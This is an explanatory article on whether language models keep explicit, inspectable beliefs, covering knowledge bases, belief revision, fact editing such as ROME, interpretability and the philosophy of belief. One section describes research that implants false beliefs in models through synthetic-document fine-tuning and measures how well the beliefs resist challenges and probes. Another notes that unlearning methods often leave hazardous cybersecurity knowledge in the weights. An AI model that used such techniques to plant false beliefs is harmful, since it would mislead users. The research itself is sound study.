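# Whether language models keep an explicit, persistent and inspectable epistemic state, and what this means for reasoning

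## What an explicit epistemic state is, and where a language model could keep one

An epistemic state is everything a system holds true, false or undecided at a given time, along with how strongly it holds each item and, in richer versions, on what grounds. The idea comes from logic and from knowledge representation, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI). It is now part of a dispute about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chatbots answer questions on almost any subject, often correctly, so most people credit them with knowledge. Critics object that nobody can find that knowledge as a set of items, read it, or correct one item without changing the rest. Other researchers reply that the state exists but takes work to read. Both sides judge language models against an older kind of program.

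### Telling and asking

The classical design has a knowledge base, which stores statements in a formal language, and an inference engine, a separate program that draws conclusions from them. In *The Logic of Knowledge Bases*, Levesque and Lakemeyer (2022) describe the aim as giving the system the knowledge it needs and letting it work out the rest, rather than programming it for one particular task.

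Hector Levesque had already made the idea precise in *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984), which characterises a knowledge base by what people can ask it or tell it, regardless of its internal structures. Motta's *The logic of knowledge bases* (2002), a review of the first edition of Levesque and Lakemeyer's book, explains that Tell and Ask each take a sentence and an epistemic state. Tell returns a new epistemic state, and Ask returns yes or no. The state is the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, that fit what the system has learned so far.

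Suppose the system has learned only that Mary has a teacher. The teacher is Carol in some of the remaining worlds and Bob in others. If asked whether Mary has a teacher, the system answers yes, because she has one in every remaining world. If asked whether Carol is her teacher, it answers no, meaning "not known", and it also answers no if asked whether Carol is *not* her teacher. Each new Tell removes worlds, and a system with complete knowledge has exactly one left.

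A separate store of facts lets different routines use the same fact. Brachman and Levesque's textbook *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2004) illustrates this with two small programs that print the colours of things and produce identical output. The first has a line for each object: for snow, print "It's white"; for grass, print "It's green". The second has one general printing rule and a list of facts, including that snow is white, that vegetation is green and that grass is a kind of vegetation. Both programs wrongly print yellow for the sky. In the second program, someone can correct that one fact, and every routine that uses the colour of the sky will then use the right colour, including routines that nobody has written yet. The first program's line about the sky is an instruction about what to print, so a new routine for painting a picture couldn't use it.

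Brachman and Levesque admit that the second program is slower, because it has to look up facts and reason with them while it runs. For a fixed set of tasks, building the knowledge into the procedures may work better. They expect the separate store to be useful when nobody can list the tasks in advance. For example, someone who reads that about half of Peru's population lives in the Andes doesn't yet know what they will use that fact for.

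### Why a list of beliefs is not enough

The simplest formal treatment represents a belief state as a set of sentences. In the dominant theory of belief revision, the set also contains everything that follows logically from its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls this theory the AGM model, after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson.

A list of beliefs isn't enough to determine how an agent should revise them. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern describe an agent who believes both *p* and *q* but believes *q* more strongly. If she learns that the two cannot both be true, she should drop *p*, but the list {*p*, *q*} doesn't show which belief is stronger.

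Booth and Meyer (2011), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, give a sharper example. Two agents have exactly the same beliefs. Both believe *p*, "the trains are running", and are undecided about *q*, "the roads are jammed". Both then learn that the trains are not running. One thinks a breakdown is the most likely reason, so it concludes that the roads are jammed. The other thinks a public holiday is more likely, so it concludes that the roads are clear. Each agent ranks the four combinations of *p* and *q* by plausibility. Both put the two combinations where *p* is true at the top, but they order the other two in opposite ways. When they learn that *p* is false, each moves to the most plausible combination left.

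So an epistemic state has to specify both current beliefs and how they would change. Booth and Meyer take this definition from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, who in 1997 made the strategy for revising beliefs part of the state. *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* (2025) restates the definition using conditional beliefs, of the form "I will believe β whenever I believe α". Darwiche and Pearl proved that a set of beliefs and conditional beliefs meets their conditions exactly when it can be derived from a suitable plausibility ranking of possible worlds.

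A list of every sentence a chatbot agrees with would not fully capture its epistemic state, because it would leave out what the chatbot would conclude on hearing something new. The definition does not require the state to be written down, so a system with regular enough dispositions to revise its beliefs would have an epistemic state, though that state might not be explicit.

### A program that keeps its reasons

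Jon Doyle built a program in 1979 that makes the further demand concrete. Doyle at first called it a truth maintenance system, and later a reason maintenance system. It stores beliefs as nodes, and for each inference it stores a reason, which is a record of the nodes that must be present, the nodes that must be absent, and the conclusion. Suppose a website lists a shop's opening time as nine, and Ana, who works there, starts when the shop opens. The program would hold:

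1. The website lists nine as the opening time. (A premise.)
2. The shop opens at nine. (Reason: 1, as long as "the website is out of date" is absent.)
3. Ana starts when the shop opens. (A premise.)
4. Ana starts at nine. (Reason: 2 and 3.)

Now someone withdraws the website as a source. The program removes item 1, then item 2, which has lost its only reason, and then item 4, which has now lost its only reason too. Item 3 stays because it never depended on the website. If Ana's contract had also given nine as her starting time, item 4 would have had a second reason and would have stayed. Under the rule in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992), a derived belief stays exactly as long as at least one non-circular argument supports it.

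The program does not interpret its nodes, and Doyle complains that many accounts wrongly credit it with keeping beliefs consistent. If someone added "Ana starts at ten" as a premise, the program would keep both starting times until somebody marked the pair as a contradiction.

Some theorists doubt that a reasoner needs records of its reasons. Peter Gärdenfors and Gilbert Harman held that beliefs need only fit together, whatever their history. Gärdenfors argued that storing reasons takes too much computation, and both cited experiments in which people rarely remembered why they believed things. Doyle replied that a ranking of beliefs rich enough to recover the reasons takes at least as much computation to keep up to date. The psychological objection is harder to answer. If people still reason after losing most of their reasons, a chatbot's lack of such records does not by itself show that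 it does not reason.

### Four properties that come apart

Ana's case shows four properties that critics say language models lack. The state is explicit because "the shop opens at nine" is a separate item that someone can find, read and change. It is persistent because the item stays until there is a reason to change it. It is inspectable because an outsider can read the file without relying on the program's answers. The store is also separate from the procedures that reason with it, so an engineer could replace Doyle's algorithm with a faster one without changing Ana's hours, or vice versa.

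A system can have some of these properties and lack others. Notes on a blackboard that a cleaner wipes every night are explicit and inspectable but do not persist. The first colour program persists, and a programmer can read it, but its knowledge is not separate from the code that prints its answers. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes memory stores that hold long lists of numbers instead of sentences. Such a store is separate from the model that uses it, because engineers can update it without retraining the model, but nobody can read a belief in it.

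Inspectability also depends on who has access. If Doyle's program ran behind a web form that returned only answers, its owner could still inspect its epistemic state, but its users could not. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) formalizes this situation as the "text-only observation model", in which the user receives only the response, without probabilities, a record of sources, or a trace of what caused the answer.

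Levesque's 1984 definition of a knowledge base fits awkwardly here because it depends only on how a system handles Ask and Tell. A chatbot that handled both correctly would count as a knowledge base, whatever was inside it. The dispute over language models is therefore partly about behaviour, which anyone can test from outside, and partly about how the models are built.

### How a language model produces a word

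Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes language models as mathematical models of how tokens are distributed in a vast body of human-written text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character such as a comma.

Nearly all current chatbots use a design called the transformer, or a close relative of it. Suppose a transformer is given the text "The shop opens at nine. Ana starts when it opens, so Ana starts at". Software splits the text into tokens and converts each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position draw in information from earlier positions, so the numbers at the final "at" can come to reflect the "nine" near the beginning. A second operation then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer,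 the model turns the numbers at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It might give "nine" 90 per cent, "eight" 2 per cent, and thousands of others almost nothing. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the multipliers inside the layers, and training sets them. The model predicts the next token across an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really came next would have scored higher. Broersen (2025) explains in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots* that further training on selected examples then makes the model take turns in a dialogue and carry out requests. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. The activations are the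 numbers that the layers compute from a particular text, and they differ for every text.

The loop has no separate steps for fetching a fact and then applying a rule to it. Any remembering or reasoning the model does happens in the same multiplications, which is the basis for the complaint that models don't separate the two.

### Five places to look

If a chatbot has an epistemic state, it could be in the network's weights, its activations, or one of three kinds of text and records outside the network.

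| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training set, the same for every conversation | Until the developer trains or edits the model again | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public; the numbers do not read as facts |
| Activations | The numbers the model computes from the current text | While the model works on that text | People with access to the running model, and only with special tools |
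| Context | The text the model receives: instructions, the conversation so far, any documents | Until the conversation ends or older text no longer fits | The user, apart from instructions that the operator hides |
| Written reasoning | Step-by-step text the model produces before its answer | Often only until the answer is finished | The developer; users may get all of it, a summary or nothing |
| Outside stores | Files, databases and notes that software passes to and from the model | Until someone deletes or changes them | Anyone with permission, if the entries are in plain language |

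Researchers can inspect activations with tools such as truth probes, which are small classifiers trained to tell whether a model treats a statement as true. Software usually saves the activations for earlier tokens to avoid computing them twice, but it could discard them and recompute them from the text.

Gao and colleagues find problems with every place where an agent now stores what it learns. Knowledge in the weights isn't in a form that people can read, cite or move to another model. Context is expensive, models use long contexts unevenly, and the contents are lost when the session ends. External stores last, but each usually belongs to one system, and the software mostly adds and retrieves entries without repairing the collection as a body of knowledge.

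Outside stores still come closest to having all four properties, but a model can ignore what they contain. Suppose a file attached to a chatbot lists the shop's opening time as ten, and the chatbot keeps answering "nine". The entry is explicit, persistent, inspectable and separate, but it would be odd to call it what the system believes. Brachman and Levesque quote the philosopher Brian Smith's condition that, in a system built on represented knowledge, outsiders can read the structures as statements *and* those structures cause the behaviour that shows the knowledge. A readable store that the model ignores doesn't meet the second requirement. Weights do cause behaviour, but they don't meet the first unless someone finds a way to read them.

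### Dietterich's diagnosis and design

In the slides for *What's Wrong with Large Language Models*, Thomas Dietterich (2024), a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, summarises the critics' claim by calling language models "probabilistic models of knowledge bases" rather than knowledge bases. His example is a small table of executives and the states they work in, with Phil Knight in Oregon and Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Marc Benioff in California. Karen Lynch is not in the table, so a database queried for her state returns "unknown". A statistical model of the same table returns California with 75 per cent probability and Oregon with 25 per cent, matching the proportions in the rows, although the right answer is Rhode Island.

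Statistical models of databases are useful for some tasks, such as flagging an age of "2023" as a probable typing error, but Dietterich argues that nobody should look up a fact in one. He attributes several familiar faults of language models to using a statistical model this way: false and self-contradictory answers, facts that are hard to update because they are stored in the weights, and answers that can't be traced to a document. He adds that models replace an unusual truth with a likelier falsehood, which he calls "auto-correcting the world". His figures on errors and planning come from GPT-4 and other models of its time, so they are little evidence about current ones. His diagnosis doesn't depend on those figures, because it concerns how the systems are built.

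The toy model kept only the proportions of states and discarded the rows, but a language model can also store many individual rows. It can place Zuckerberg in California without using an average, so the analogy does not show that nothing is stored. The analogy works well for cases where a row is missing, because the model always produces a distribution over next words, and "unknown" is only one of the possible answers.

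Other critics make similar-sounding claims that need different evidence. Coppola (2026), in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, objects that nobody can ask a model what it believes, why, or whether its beliefs are consistent. A good enough reading method would answer most of that objection. Broersen accepts that chatbots have knowledge in the loose sense that a book does, but denies that this knowledge is the basis of what they say. He thinks more data and more training will not help, because training on text never connects the two. His objection concerns the second half of Smith's condition, and better reading tools would not answer it unless they also showed that the knowledge they found was the basis of what the chatbot says.

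Dietterich proposes splitting the language model into modules. One would understand and generate language, some would store factual knowledge, common sense and a memory of past episodes, and others would plan and reason formally. A supervising module would coordinate them. The facts would go into a knowledge graph, a network of things joined by named relations. For example, KTNV-TV, a Las Vegas television station, has an "owner" link to the E. W. Scripps Company and an "affiliated with" link to the ABC network. In a conversation, the system would first update a "situation model", a record of what it and the user each believe, have asserted and are trying to do. It would then fetch the facts it needed from the graph and compose a reply. Dietterich expects the factual part of such a system to be free of hallucinations (fluent false statements), easy to update, consistent, and able to cite its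 sources.

Neuroscience partly inspired the design. Dietterich cites *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023), which distinguishes command of a language's rules and patterns from the ability to understand and use language in the world. Dietterich adds that separate brain regions seem to handle the functions in the design. That makes modules reasonable to try, though it can't show that a machine needs them.

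The slides list several limitations of the proposal. A single graph assumes one coherent truth, but people disagree and scientific evidence is sometimes inconclusive. A graph's links also can't easily represent general rules, actions with preconditions, or processes such as a container filling with water. One precedent for the proposal is NELL, a program that collected facts from 2010 to 2018 and weighed the evidence for and against each. Researchers have also trained language models together with an external store of facts, which directly tests part of the proposal.

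### The reply, and the price of the classical design

Researchers who think models already have an epistemic state look for it in the activations. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) cites evidence that some internal patterns accompany stable recall and others accompany less reliable extrapolation. It proposes estimating which of the two is happening from signals such as whether repeated samples agree. The paper uses "epistemic state" to mean the *kind* of thinking in progress, recall or guesswork, which is narrower than a record of what the model holds true. It presents this state as a theoretical construct. Gao and colleagues want explicit stores, but they report that researchers have extracted facts from models with fill-in-the-blank questions, traced some to particular computations, and occasionally decoded them with simple mathematics. If such methods keep improving, how explicit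 a model's knowledge is will depend partly on the tools for reading it.

The classical systems never achieved the ideal at scale. Gao and colleagues note that Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand, took large investments and remained incomplete. Coppola, who favours formal systems, blames the labour involved, because experts had to write every grammar rule and dictionary entry, and coverage grew only as fast as they could write. Coppola now wants language models to write the rules and entries, and has so far shown a grammar that handles 33 sentences.

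Such systems were also brittle, because they failed abruptly on anything outside what someone had written down. Either colour program prints "Beats me" when asked about an object outside its facts. Strict logic makes a system more brittle. A purely deductive system told that Tweety is a bird cannot conclude that Tweety flies, since Tweety might be an ostrich. If two of its facts contradict each other, every sentence follows from them. Brachman and Levesque discuss looser forms of reasoning that avoid both results but sometimes reach wrong conclusions or miss correct ones. Dietterich criticises large language models but calls them "our first case of creating a broadly-knowledgeable AI system".

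## How facts are stored in a model's weights and what happens when one is changed

In Doyle's program, someone can change the shop's opening time by editing one entry, and Ana's starting time changes with it. A language model also holds facts that don't come from the conversation. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", even GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, will continue with "Seattle". Training must have put that fact into the weights, but not necessarily as a separate item. Researchers have looked for separate items by tracing where an answer comes from and by trying to overwrite it.

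### Feed-forward layers as memories

Researchers call the step that follows attention in each transformer layer a feed-forward layer. Feed-forward layers contain about two-thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argue that these layers work as memories in which keys look up values:

FF(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + f(x·k₃)v₃ + …

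Here x is the list of numbers at one position, and each key k and value v is a list of numbers learned in training. The product x·k is large when x resembles the key, and f replaces negative results with zero. The layer therefore compares its input with every key and adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches. Each key-value pair belongs to one neuron, and the output of f is that neuron's activation.

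Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 training passages that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers they had more to do with meaning, such as text about television shows. Some values in the upper layers also favoured the word that came next in their key's best match. This happened for up to 3.5 per cent of neurons, far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance.

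These keys respond to kinds of text, and a single neuron seldom determines the answer, so this "memory" is not a table of facts. A typical passage activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any of its individual neurons.

### Overwriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the point at which a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts, first normally and then with random noise added to the numbers representing the subject (such as "Space Needle"), so that the model tended to lose the answer. Then they kept the noise but restored the activations at one position and layer to their values from the normal run, and repeated this across the network. If restoring the activations at one point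 brings the answer back, those activations carry information that the answer depends on.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single point in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of the effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later carries this information to the end of the sentence.

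They tested this with an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one matrix in one of the middle layers. Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME first needs a key, k′. It gives the model "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts and averages the activations of the layer's neurons at the name's last token. (The key here is the whole pattern of activity across the layer, whereas Geva and colleagues had one key per neuron.) Next it needs a value, v′. It searches for an output that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer produces it at that position, and that changes the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible. The last step writes the pair into W, the matrix that turns the pattern of activity into the layer's output:

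Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, where Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′)

C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and the superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying the new matrix by k′ gives Wk′ + (v′ − Wk′), which is v′. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k′)ᵀk, which is small when k has little in common with k′.

When the edited model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", the activity at the end of the name is close to k′, so the layer's output is close to v′. Attention carries this output forward to the last word, and the model continues with "Paris".

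The edit has a narrow effect, although it slightly changes nearly every number in the matrix. Meng and colleagues made 7,500 such edits to GPT-2 XL, each replacing a true fact with a false one. The model then preferred the new fact in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when they reworded the prompt. On similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it preferred the right answer 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new statement, lowered that figure to 40.4 per cent. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine. It still mistakenly called the physicist Robert Millikan an astronomer, as it had before the edit. ROME changes one fact at a time, but *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) reports that its successor, MEMIT,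 can change up to 10,000 at once.

### What an edit leaves unchanged

An edit can pass all those tests and still leave the facts that depend on it unchanged. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), checking whether other facts that should change as a result did. For example, a model edited to say that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also list Jack among Lily-Rose Depp's siblings. The editing methods of the time often failed such tests, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. This may be partly because, under ROME's formula, the edit acts when the model reads the edited subject's name, and a question about Lily-Rose produces a different key.

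An edit to a fact may not apply when the same fact is stated in reverse order. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. Ordinary training has a similar limit. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave the right name no more probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed the same problem with real people. It correctly named celebrities' parents 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time.

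The models could reverse a statement that was in the prompt, but they couldn't retrieve a fact from their weights in the reverse direction. A database of composers and works can be searched by either column because its records are separate from the lookup procedure, whereas in a model's weights, the cue that retrieves a fact seems to be part of how training stored it. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). Models still generally handled reversals better with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning, but fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse facts that belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Fine-tuning also worked better when the training text included inferences that a model had drawn from facts in its prompt.

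In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues raised a different doubt, about whether tracing finds where a fact is stored. Averaged over many facts, ROME's edits had worked best in about the same middle layers that tracing picked out. But for individual facts, they found that a strong tracing effect was a very weak predictor of whether an edit would succeed. The link remained very weak when they made the editing task more like tracing, by erasing a fact, strengthening one the model already had, or adding noise to the subject. So when ROME successfully writes "Paris" into a layer, this shows that the layer can change the answer, but not that "Seattle" was stored there. Meng and colleagues had themselves guessed that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

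It isn't obvious what a perfect edit would do, either. If the Space Needle is in Paris, someone may have moved it there, or the French may have built it. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase and colleagues, 2024) lists 12 open problems, several of this kind. The new statement is true in many possible worlds, and its correct consequences depend on what else the model believes. Booth and Meyer's two agents received the same news about the trains and reasonably drew opposite conclusions about the roads. For their test, Hase and colleagues built a partly artificial world from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so that an ideal reasoner following the rules of probability could supply the correct answers. The language model they edited fell short of that standard.

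### Training a false belief into a model

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can treat a false statement the way it treats things it learned in ordinary training. They compared three ways of implanting the statement, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The first was the most convincing of 20 prompts that another model had written. The second was AlphaEdit, an editing method that, like ROME, treats a weight matrix as a store of keys and values. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the statement as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

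To limit the problem of open consequences, they wrote several paragraphs about a world in which each statement was true, including background and implications. They used 24 false statements of four kinds:

| Kind of statement | Example | Trained-in belief under challenge | Could a strict probe tell it from the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held | No |
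| Earlier event, false but conceivable | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Yes |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways. The first is generality, or whether the model uses the statement in tasks that never mention it. To test the false statement that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false statement or the true one. Answers usually fitted the false statement when the model had learned it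 from the prompt or from document training, but not when it had been edited with AlphaEdit.

AlphaEdit struggles partly because editors of its kind link a subject to an object, so the researchers had to cut each story into short statements. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" had too little context for the model to connect it with the rest of the story. Adding enough context made the key noisy, because the key comes from activations at the end of the subject's name, which also reflect the words before it. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each statement did not reliably help.

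The second measure is robustness. The researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a passage containing the false statement, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Models often abandoned beliefs that came only from a prompt but mostly kept those from document training, and the trained models sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made little difference in Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, which changed sides partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. Slocum and colleagues suspect that reasoning training gives models little incentive to question what they already believe. The test stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, which is short for a reasoning model, because Qwen began repeating itself beyond that.

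The third measure applied truth probes to the model's activations. Ordinary probes, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the trained-in falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. But they did much the same for falsehoods given only in a prompt, which the model often abandoned when challenged, so passing this test is weak evidence of belief. In a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers searched for any single direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. This method detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a falsehood, since the probe may have picked up quirks of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

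We learn the most about how weights store a belief from cases where the belief is brittle. A model trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated it. The model probably didn't use a single stored entry about gravity for both tasks.

Plausible beliefs held up better, but creating them took far more than changing one line. Belief usually appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The documents also had to be varied, because paraphrases of a single description were enough for direct questions but worked much less well when the model had to use the belief elsewhere. Removing every sign of a credible source had little effect, so the training apparently did not make belief depend much on who was making the claim. The model also brought up the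 belief when asked about other subjects. One early version had learned a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and mentioned it when someone asked about choosing a career in health policy. Mixing in web pages and marking the synthetic documents with a tag made this less frequent, but did not return it to the original level.

Slocum and colleagues implanted beliefs that the model applied to questions several steps removed from them and defended in argument. This is good evidence that training can do more than teach a model to repeat sentences. The method worked as well or better in larger models, and especially well in GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tried. It did not require finding where any fact is stored in the weights.

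### Whether a neuron has one job

If neurons are readable, people might still find the items that editing missed, but for years most researchers thought neurons were not readable. Anthropic (2023) reported that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to translate neuron activity into a longer list of less mixed features.

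Evidence for neurons has since grown. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states its finding in its title. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. The dispute became public in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. In newer networks a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, and each sign is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He warns that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

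On this view, a neuron's seemingly unrelated functions often developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. The summary also includes scepticism from Chris Potts of Stanford, who called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings.

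Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes a more careful claim. It reports that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the specialised "expert" layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, but some mixed unrelated roles. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9 per cent limit on increased error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Nobody could follow that many neurons by eye, even if each had a clear role.

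The connections between readable parts may also be hard to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the older view that each neuron contributes to several features, and add that even with a perfect list of features, some weights between parts that never work together would still be large, because all the parts pass information through a limited set of numbers. Someone reading the weights could mistake those links for knowledge.

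If Cammarata is right, neurons mostly detect or contribute a concept, whereas a fact relates several concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the model's output. They found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Yet a neuron that adds only one concept can still contribute to unrelated facts. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, so changing what it adds could disturb both facts.

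Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable. That would make the weights more inspectable than critics suppose, but not explicit, which requires that someone can change one belief by itself. If Cammarata is wrong, facts might still be separate items in another description of the network, such as the features that autoencoders find.

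Removing a fact is harder than adding one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the weights.

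## Whether a model's internal states count as beliefs

The philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that a system has no beliefs in the ordinary sense of the word if its memory spreads each fact across many parts that also store other facts.

### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues were writing about people. They treated the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, which philosophers call folk psychology, as a theory that could turn out to be false. They took the theory to include a claim they named propositional modularity. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan quotes the definition, on which beliefs and desires are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing behaviour and other mental states. This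 means that someone can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay the same, that each belief has a content a sentence can express, and that one belief can cause an action while others play no part in it. For example, Ana may know both that the shop opens at nine and that the bakery next door sells out by ten, and leave home early because of only one of these beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small neural network to judge 16 simple sentences, such as "dogs have fur", true or false, and trained another on the same sentences plus one more. The two networks' weights differed throughout, so nobody could point to the part that held the extra sentence. Each judgement also drew on many weights at once, so it made little sense to ask which stored sentence had caused a given answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, folk psychology is wrong about what is in our heads, and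 there are no beliefs.

Applied to people, the argument relied on a guess that the brain works like a neural network. Language models are neural networks, so the same argument would show that chatbots lack beliefs even if people have them, provided it covers networks of their kind. It may not, because Stich later described the target as "certain sorts" of network models. The evidence from model editing is mixed. ROME can change one fact in a model and leave most similar facts alone, which looks like functional discreteness. But facts that depend on the edited one often stay the same, so it is less clear that the edit adds a belief with the right content.

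Some philosophers deny that saying someone believes something makes a claim about how the brain stores the belief. Egan defends this minimal reading of folk psychology. Egan thinks a science can leave beliefs out of the things it describes without implying that there are none, just as it can leave out tables and chairs.

Another reply is to look for separate beliefs in a network's activations rather than its weights. Ramsey and colleagues anticipated this reply and argued that activations are temporary, while a person still believes that dogs have fur when thinking about something else. Their argument raises a difficulty for current researchers, who mostly look for a language model's beliefs in its activations.

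### Truth as the standard of belief

Even if a model has internal states that represent the world, they might not be beliefs. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can learn from things that know nothing. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't know which animals went by. The paper therefore rejects the argument that a chatbot knows that Paris is the capital of France, and so must believe it.

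Hofweber and colleagues argue that belief differs from other representations in its standard of correctness, which is truth. Someone who falsely *believes* they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, even if the belief makes them a more confident cook, while someone who only *imagines* it has not. A different standard applies to the internal states of a model trained only to predict text. Those states succeed when they improve its predictions, which a false but simple picture of the world could do. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs.

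Chatbots get further training, though, and part of it rewards truthful answers. This training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truth, so those states can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text chosen for being true, could have the same effect. They admit that human raters reward answers the raters think are true, which may be too loose a connection to truth.

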